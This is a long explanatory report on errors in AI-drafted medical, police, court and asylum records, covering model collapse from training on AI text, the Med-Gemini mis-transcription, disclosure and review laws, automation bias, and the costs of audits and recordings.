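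Two doctors also corrected 100 discharge summaries from four generations of models until they were fit to use. They had to change 57% of the text in the first generation, 65% in the second and an average of 88% in the third and fourth. The first model had learned from real summaries, so the system was poor even before it was trained on any AI-written text. The paper argues that busy doctors could miss the problems in such notes, but this test can't show that, because these two were asked to find and fix them.

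Mixing in real reports prevented much of the damage. The table shows each fourth-generation model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real reports. The original model scored about 5.4.

| Share of real reports in the training data | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

A good perplexity score did not guarantee varied writing. When 25% of the training reports were real, the model's output contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 when none were. Selecting the training reports for quality and variety raised this to 93, still far fewer than a radiologist needs. Adding more AI-written reports worsened perplexity to 346.6. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the training data may need to be real.

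These experiments show what can happen in a closed loop, which the researchers acknowledge is faster and more controlled than real life. GPT-2 is also tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers tried a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary grew instead of shrinking, but most of the added words were irrelevant, and terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

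AI scribes' notes also differ from the AI-written text in these experiments. Each note describes a new conversation with a real patient, so rare diseases keep entering the data, and a doctor may correct the draft. A more realistic concern is that scribes repeatedly omit the same kinds of detail. If most products miss key mental health information, as they did in Ontario's test, a model trained on their notes could learn to omit it too.

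Developers could limit this risk if they knew which notes AI had drafted. Some AI-written notes are easy to identify because researchers create them deliberately. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), for example, examines such notes on the scale of a million. AI-drafted notes are harder to identify in ordinary patient files. He et al. want hospitals to permanently label AI-generated text, and cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI in 2024. Any AI-drafted notes those hospitals filed without a label will be difficult to identify later.

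### Do scribes learn from doctors' corrections?

A doctor's edits to an AI scribe's notes would be useful training data because they show what the scribe got wrong. At least one vendor can see these edits, since the maker of the scribe at UC Davis shared editing data with the researchers, but that doesn't mean it used them for training.

It is not publicly clear whether scribe companies in general train their models on notes that doctors have edited. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, writes that the companies typically do not disclose how they handle data, who has access to it or which models they use. Cullen was writing about Australia, where more than 40% of doctors use scribes. Nabla discloses more than most about its speech recognition model, but it describes people annotating recordings by hand, which is different from training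 on notes that doctors edited at work.

Training on edited notes could improve a scribe if doctors edit carefully. But a vendor that treated every signed note as correct would teach its next model the errors that doctors had missed, many of them probably omissions.

### An error that Google traced to training data

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a specific false statement from one person's official record into a later AI model. The closest known case is a wrong word in the output of Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes how Google trained these models further on medical data, including radiology.

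In one published example, Med-Gemini reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a brain scan. An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. The basal ganglia in the brain help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem, but there are no "basilar ganglia". According to The Verge, the neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error and told Google, which changed the word in its blog post without saying so and called it a typo. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original output and added an explanation.

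Corrado and Barral (2024) write in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model "has learned from the training data", and that the meaning of the report is unchanged. Shah disagreed about the risk, telling The Verge, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was more likely a hallucination than a typo.

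Google's account is plausible, and the company is in the best position to know what its training data contains. But it did not publish the reports containing the wrong word, and it did not say how often the word appeared or whether typists or speech recognition software had made the mistake. Outsiders can't check because the training data came from confidential medical records.

Even if Google is right, the model learned a common mistake, not one patient's false entry. The London man's false diabetes entry would be in one record among perhaps millions, and would probably have no noticeable effect on a model trained on them. But it could affect his own care much sooner, if another AI tool used his uncorrected record to write the next summary.

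## What checks the law requires and whether they work

Most legal safeguards for AI-written records depend on a person who reads the text and takes responsibility for it. That check failed when an AI summary wrongly recorded a healthy London man as diabetic, and the member of staff who was supposed to correct it saved the original by mistake. Some laws also make institutions disclose that they used AI, require evidence that the software is safe before anyone uses it, or let people challenge a record of what they said.

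### Disclosing AI use and keeping the first draft

Utah and California require police to disclose when AI has helped write a report. Utah's law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, took effect on May 7, 2025. California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the Penal Code, goes further and took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Reports whose narrative AI drafted from camera footage or an officer's dictation | Any police record made wholly or partly with generative AI |
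| Disclosure | A fixed sentence, plus the name of every AI program used | A disclaimer in any wording |
| Signature | Officer confirms having reviewed the report and that its facts are true | Author confirms having read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as the final report | No duty to keep it |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage it worked from | None |

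When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software discarded its first drafts. Under California's law, a police department can now use a version that does this only if the department saves the first draft itself. A defence lawyer can use the saved draft to see which sentences the model wrote and whether the officer changed any of them. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association backed the law in a California State Senate press release, arguing that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

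California law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This addresses one argument against keeping drafts, because a lawyer should not be able to present an invented detail in a draft as something the officer once said. The clause does not mention witnesses, who face the same risk when AI drafts their statements.

The law also doesn't require the agency to keep the footage for as long as it keeps the report, although the audit trail must identify that footage. The law applies to AI that drafts narratives, so it probably doesn't cover a plain AI transcript of an interview. Utah's wording is broader and might cover a transcript, if a court accepts that speech recognition is "generative". Neither law sets a penalty for an officer who signs a report without reading it.

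A Utah bill from 2026, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, would have addressed this last problem indirectly. Some report-writing tools have optional safeguards, such as requiring a minimum amount of editing or planting obvious errors in a draft to see whether the officer removes them. Some American departments have switched such safeguards off. The bill would have required Utah's police to publish which safeguards they used and whether officers could switch them off. The state Senate passed it 28–0, but it did not become law, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation.

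### Requiring a person to check

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in US healthcare. A federal rule under it, which took effect in July 2024, covers hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
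- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions. The rule specifies that the reviewer must be able to read both languages, which is unusually precise. Without that requirement, a doctor who reads only English could approve instructions in Armenian without being able to detect errors. Finding a translator is difficult when a patient is ready to go home at midnight, but a hospital can prepare by having common instructions translated in advance, as a police force can with its consent forms.

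European courts have softer rules than Ohio, which bans AI interpreting in legal proceedings. In June 2026, CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, adopted its non-binding *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings*. Under the guidelines, courts that use AI for interpreting should provide human oversight and, where necessary, a way to verify or correct the output. The guidelines also advise particular caution with live speech, where meaning can depend on context and intention.

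CEPEJ also recommends that courts ask the speaker to clarify an ambiguous statement on the record, rather than expect the interpreter to resolve it. Translation apps usually output only one meaning, as in the "su chicle" example. Courts should document the type of interpreting and the technology used, but this would help little in a dispute like the one in Kansas, where the trooper was known to have used Google Translate but nobody knew what it had displayed.

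Minnesota's draft bill on official court reporters (*A bill for an act relating to official court reporters*) is much more specific. A qualified reporter would have to check any AI output used for the official record, certify that it was accurate and name the tool. The court would have to document who checked it and how. Courts could not use AI for this purpose until the state's supreme court set rules for human oversight. The draft proposes a start date of January 1, 2027.

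Naming the tool would have helped the Indiana judges in *Williams*, but one clause in the Minnesota draft could let errors stand. Under that clause, the human-verified record takes precedence over any "AI-generated output, transcript, or recording" that differs from it. This is sensible when the other version is an unchecked AI draft, but if the clause also covers the court's ordinary audio, a reporter's mistake would take precedence over the recording that proves it wrong. The drafters could avoid this by having the source recording settle any dispute about wording.

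### Do AI scribes need approval as medical devices?

In Great Britain, an AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises is not a medical device and does not have to be registered as one. This was unclear until July 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, NHS England's 2025 guidance told hospitals to register a scribe if it qualified as a device because it used generative AI for further processing, "such as summarisation". Few companies seem to have thought that this applied to them. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes marketed to UK clinicians in November 2025, and the companies selling them claimed that nine were devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class.

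The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) settled the question on July 29, 2026 with its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. The table summarises the guidance's examples.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation | No |
| Organises information for a medication or problem list, which a clinician confirms | No |
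| Suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary for a clinician to edit | No |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Files notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

NHS England removed its explanation of device law when the MHRA's guidance came out, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, but some confusion remains about registration. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, says suppliers will "generally need to be registered" under device law to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. But NHS England's current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for registration only "as applicable", and under the MHRA's examples an ordinary scribe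 does not need it. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, under which it is still uncertain whether an ordinary scribe needs registration.

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, not on how much harm an error could cause. A scribe that invents an aspirin allergy could endanger a patient, but the MHRA does not consider that an unintended output alone gives a product a new purpose. It still expects manufacturers to design against known hazards such as hallucination. If the advertising makes medical claims, the MHRA does not accept a disclaimer as proof that the product is not a device.

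In all five examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output. The exemption is reasonable if this review works. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates objected that clinicians are not trained to evaluate such software and will now have to judge its accuracy themselves.

NHS England applies two clinical safety standards to AI scribes, whether or not they count as medical devices. The Next Web, which counts 27 scribes in use in the English health service, therefore goes too far when it states that there is no England-wide oversight of them. The supplier has to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for its intended use. The hospital or practice writes another for its own setting, with a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring them. It should also audit notes and collect monitoring data separately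 from the manufacturer's.

The weak point is verification, because suppliers certify themselves for the national list and NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" on their documents. This resembles Ontario's reliance on companies' declarations, although the NHS asks for much more evidence. A buyer who reads that evidence critically could catch a weak product, but a small GP practice may have nobody qualified to do it.

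The rules may change again. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, opened an investigation as the MHRA published its guidance (Mills & Reeve's *AVT*, 2026). A national commission on regulating AI in healthcare published its final recommendations on September 10 (Taylor's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act and preparatory tasks

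The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include helping officials examine asylum applications, police evaluate the reliability of evidence, and judges research and interpret facts and law.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

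Many transcription and translation tools may never have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act exempts a system that performs only a "preparatory task" for one of the assessments it lists as high-risk, unless the system profiles people. The Act's preamble gives speech processing and the translation of initial documents as examples, on the grounds that such work has very little effect on the later assessment. The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies for the exemption and must document its reasons.

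This view is reasonable for software that sorts files, but not for asylum translation. The tool that changed the Afghan woman's "I" to "we" was only preparing a document, but the judge relied on that document to reject her claim. An AI summary of an asylum interview is harder to classify. A supplier could call it preparatory, while a regulator could reply that it helps an official examine the application, which is the listed use.

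### Challenging a record

EU Directive 2010/64 gives suspects and defendants in criminal cases the right to interpreting if they don't speak the language, and to written translations of essential documents, such as the charges and the judgment. They can complain if the quality is too poor to safeguard a fair trial. The directive binds every EU country except Denmark. It predates modern machine translation and doesn't mention it, so a court would have to judge an app by the same standard as an interpreter.

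A defendant has to notice a bad translation before complaining about it. The driver in the Pennsylvania case could not have known that the officer had asked her a question, because the translation she heard was a statement. A right to complain therefore works best when a lawyer or second interpreter can compare the original words with the translation afterwards, which requires a recording.

The directive doesn't cover asylum claims. But the EU's asylum procedure regulation, which has applied since June 12, 2026, requires authorities to audio-record the interview and lets applicants comment on mistranslations and misunderstandings in the written version. These provisions apply no matter how the authority produced the text, and they come closer than most AI laws to what an applicant like the Afghan woman would have needed.

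Data protection law gives people a more general right to have their records corrected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British equivalent, an organisation must correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay. It must also tell everyone it has sent the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a GP practice follows this rule when it corrects a false diagnosis, any hospital it sent the record to should correct its copy too.

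In the United States, patients can ask a provider to amend a record, and the provider normally has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. This right is much more useful when a recording exists.

Police records are different because a witness should not be able to rewrite evidence later. According to the preamble to the EU's data protection directive for police, the right to correction should not affect the content of testimony. The record has to be accurate about whether the person made the statement. On that reasoning, a witness could not remove a statement they regret but should be able to correct words the software added.

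The rules of evidence provide another chance to challenge AI output in court. US federal courts admit expert testimony under Rule 702 only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party may be able to avoid this test by presenting AI output through a non-expert witness. In an extreme example quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

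Proposed Rule 707 would require AI output offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's tests if a person giving the same evidence would have to meet them. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) sets out a revised draft that would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The other side would also get notice. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system, and what records it keeps or deletes. These questions would be useful for assessing a transcript of someone with a strong regional accent.

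The draft's text doesn't mention transcripts or translations. Typing out clear speech doesn't take an expert, so the rule might not cover an ordinary interview transcript. It seems more likely to cover a translation or a transcript of a barely audible recording.

The rule may never take effect. Commenters disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union thought AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials without experts, while the Justice Department considered the existing rules sufficient, according to Furman and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others feared that the cost of experts would favour the richer side. In May 2026 the committee chose further study over another round of public comment. It scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration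 by the Advisory Committee*). By November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Law360 reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Even without Rule 707, a lawyer can play the recording to show that the transcript is wrong. A wealthy defendant can pay someone to compare the two in full, but a public defender may have time to check only part of the recording.

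### How many errors do reviewers miss?

Suppose that 30% of draft notes contain an error, which is close to the rate in two of the scribe studies, and that reviewers correct two thirds of the faulty notes. One third of 30% is 10%, so one signed note in ten is still wrong. The result depends as much on the reviewers as on the software:

| Drafts with an error | Share of faulty drafts that reviewers correct | Signed notes still wrong |
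|---|---|---|
| 30% | Two thirds | 10% |
| 30% | 40% | 18% |
| 30% | One third | 20% |
| 15% | Two thirds | 5% |
| 15% | One third | 10% |

The 40% figure comes from the York experiments, where 40% of participants corrected a denial that the software had turned into an acknowledgement. It covers one error in one transcript, so it is only a rough guide to how often reviewers correct errors in general.

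The last row shows how better software can fail to improve the final record. If the share of faulty drafts halves, but reviewers trust the software so much that they catch only half as many faulty drafts as before, the same number of wrong notes get through. This tendency to rely too much on automatic output is called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was correct, all groups gave the right answer about 80% of the time. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

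Other tests have found smaller effects. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of earlier research, found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The size of the effect probably depends on how hard the task is and how much people trust the system.

Neither study involved checking a written draft. A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who also tested scribes at MedStar, came closer. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. Around two thirds of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Doctors may do better with notes on patients they have just seen, but this result is closer to the table's third row than to its first.

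A 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found large differences in how carefully social workers check AI-generated records. The institute interviewed 39 social workers who used AI transcription tools at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Some spent a few minutes checking a record, while others spent up to an hour. One reported that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. Such an entry in a social care file could affect decisions about the client's children.

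A short phone call needs less checking than a long assessment, so the range in checking times doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness. But it means that "a social worker reviewed this record" can describe very different amounts of work. The study relied on interviews, so it couldn't measure how many errors each kind of check caught.

The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, published a case study of the probation service's Justice Transcribe tool in October 2026. Scottish Legal News reported an estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. Probation officers said they spent less time on notes and produced better records. The time saving is plausible, but the officers' opinion of their records is weak evidence of accuracy, because it can't reflect errors they haven't noticed.

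The tool summarised about 1.5 million meetings in its first 11 months. Spread over that many meetings, a saving of 450,000 hours comes to 18 minutes each, and it would be less at the present rate of use. An officer who replayed a half-hour meeting to check the summary would lose more time than the tool had saved.

Many rules require only a signed statement that someone has reviewed the record, and Ontario did not even require its AI scribes to have a sign-off feature. Software could record how long the draft was open and whether the reviewer played any of the audio, which would be more useful than a signature and cost almost nothing. This would make it easy to identify a 3,000-word statement approved after 20 seconds. But staff would know their employer was timing them, and some would leave the document open while doing something else.

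### What better checks would cost

Researchers, regulators and patient groups have proposed several stronger checks. They catch different errors, so an institution may need more than one.

| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the recording | Privacy, security and handling requests for access | Every error, until somebody listens |
| Marking uncertain words | Reviewers' attention | Omissions, and errors the software is confident about |
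| Random audits against the audio | Trained listeners | Errors in records outside the sample |
| Letting the speaker check the text | Time, translation and safe delivery | Errors the speaker can't read or understand |
| Safety cases | Specialist work before use and after updates | Hazards that nobody thought of |

Recordings need little storage. Compressed speech takes up about 3.6 megabytes for a 15-minute consultation, so a million consultations would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The main drawback of keeping recordings is the risk to privacy, which a time limit reduces. A clinic might delete the audio a few months after the patient receives the note, while a court would need to keep it until the last possible appeal.

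A recording is much more useful if each sentence in the record links to the moment in the audio that supports it. A reviewer can then check a drug dose, for example, in ten seconds. The links also reveal some hallucinations, because an invented sentence has no audio to support it. Because the links start from sentences in the record, they don't reveal anything the record leaves out.

Speech recognition software can estimate the probability that each word it writes is correct. Highlighting the words with low probabilities takes almost no extra work and directs reviewers to possible errors. But the software may write a wrong word, such as "gun" for "gum", and still give it a high probability. If reviewers learn to read only the highlighted words, they could miss more errors than they would without highlighting. Too many highlights are also a problem, because people stop looking at warnings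 that are usually false.

Random audits measure how many errors remain after review, which is otherwise unknown. An auditor listens to the audio, ideally writes down the important facts before seeing the signed record, and then compares the two. For 100 consultations of 15 minutes each, the listening alone takes 25 hours. If ten of the 100 signed notes are wrong, the true share of wrong notes is probably between 5% and 18%. That range is narrow enough to tell a good product from a bad one, but too wide to compare two good ones.

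Detecting rare but dangerous errors requires larger samples. A clinic that checks 300 notes and finds no serious error can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It needs a separate sample of patients with a particular accent to find out whether the software works as well for them. Audits help people whose records were not sampled only if the institution acts on the findings by changing products or training reviewers.

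The speaker is often the best person to find an omission, as several patients showed when they corrected notes that their doctors had approved. The Next Web supports telling patients about the scribe and giving them their notes to check. This takes the clinic little work when the patient reads English well. It is much less useful to someone like Carlos, who could not read in any language and would have needed an interpreter to read the text back to him. Sending a record of domestic abuse to a home the victim shares with the abuser can also be dangerous.

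In criminal cases, a suspect correcting a transcript might try to improve an answer. The police can guard against this by leaving the transcript unchanged, attaching the suspect's corrections to it, and using the recording to settle any disagreement.

A safety case requires an institution to consider errors before they happen. For an AI scribe, the institution might argue that drugs the software invents will not reach patients, because the software flags any drug missing from the patient's list and a pharmacist checks new prescriptions. It must support each part of that argument with evidence. Writing a safety case takes days or weeks of specialist work, and a new version of the AI model can invalidate it. In July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to hospitals saying that their contracts should let them audit suppliers and respond to new risks, including when the AI model changes.

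Safety cases can also become a formality. After an explosion on a British Nimrod aircraft killed 14 people in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI scribe's safety case could fail in the same way if it lists "clinician reviews the note" as the protection against every hazard without citing evidence of how many errors clinicians catch.

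The main objection to heavy checking is that it cancels the time saved. In the *JAMA* study, AI scribes saved doctors 16 minutes for every eight hours of appointments. If those hours contain 24 appointments, the saving is 40 seconds each, and any additional check that takes longer than that uses more time than the scribe saves.

This is a strong argument against replaying every consultation, but it has much less force against checking only the parts where an error would be most dangerous. A doctor can compare just the drugs, doses and allergies with the audio. A prosecutor can have someone transcribe only the passages that the jury will hear. An audit takes one person a few days, rather than adding a few minutes to everyone's work. Some users might also accept a tool that saved no time, because it lets them look at the patient or witness instead of a keyboard.

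Estimates of time saved also tend to leave out the work that errors create for other people. When a hospital files a wrong diagnosis, the patient may spend hours getting it removed, and another clinic may order tests to disprove it. When the police don't check an interview transcript, a defence lawyer has to listen to the recording. An institution that counts only its own staff's time will underestimate the benefit of checking, because much of that benefit goes to people outside the institution.
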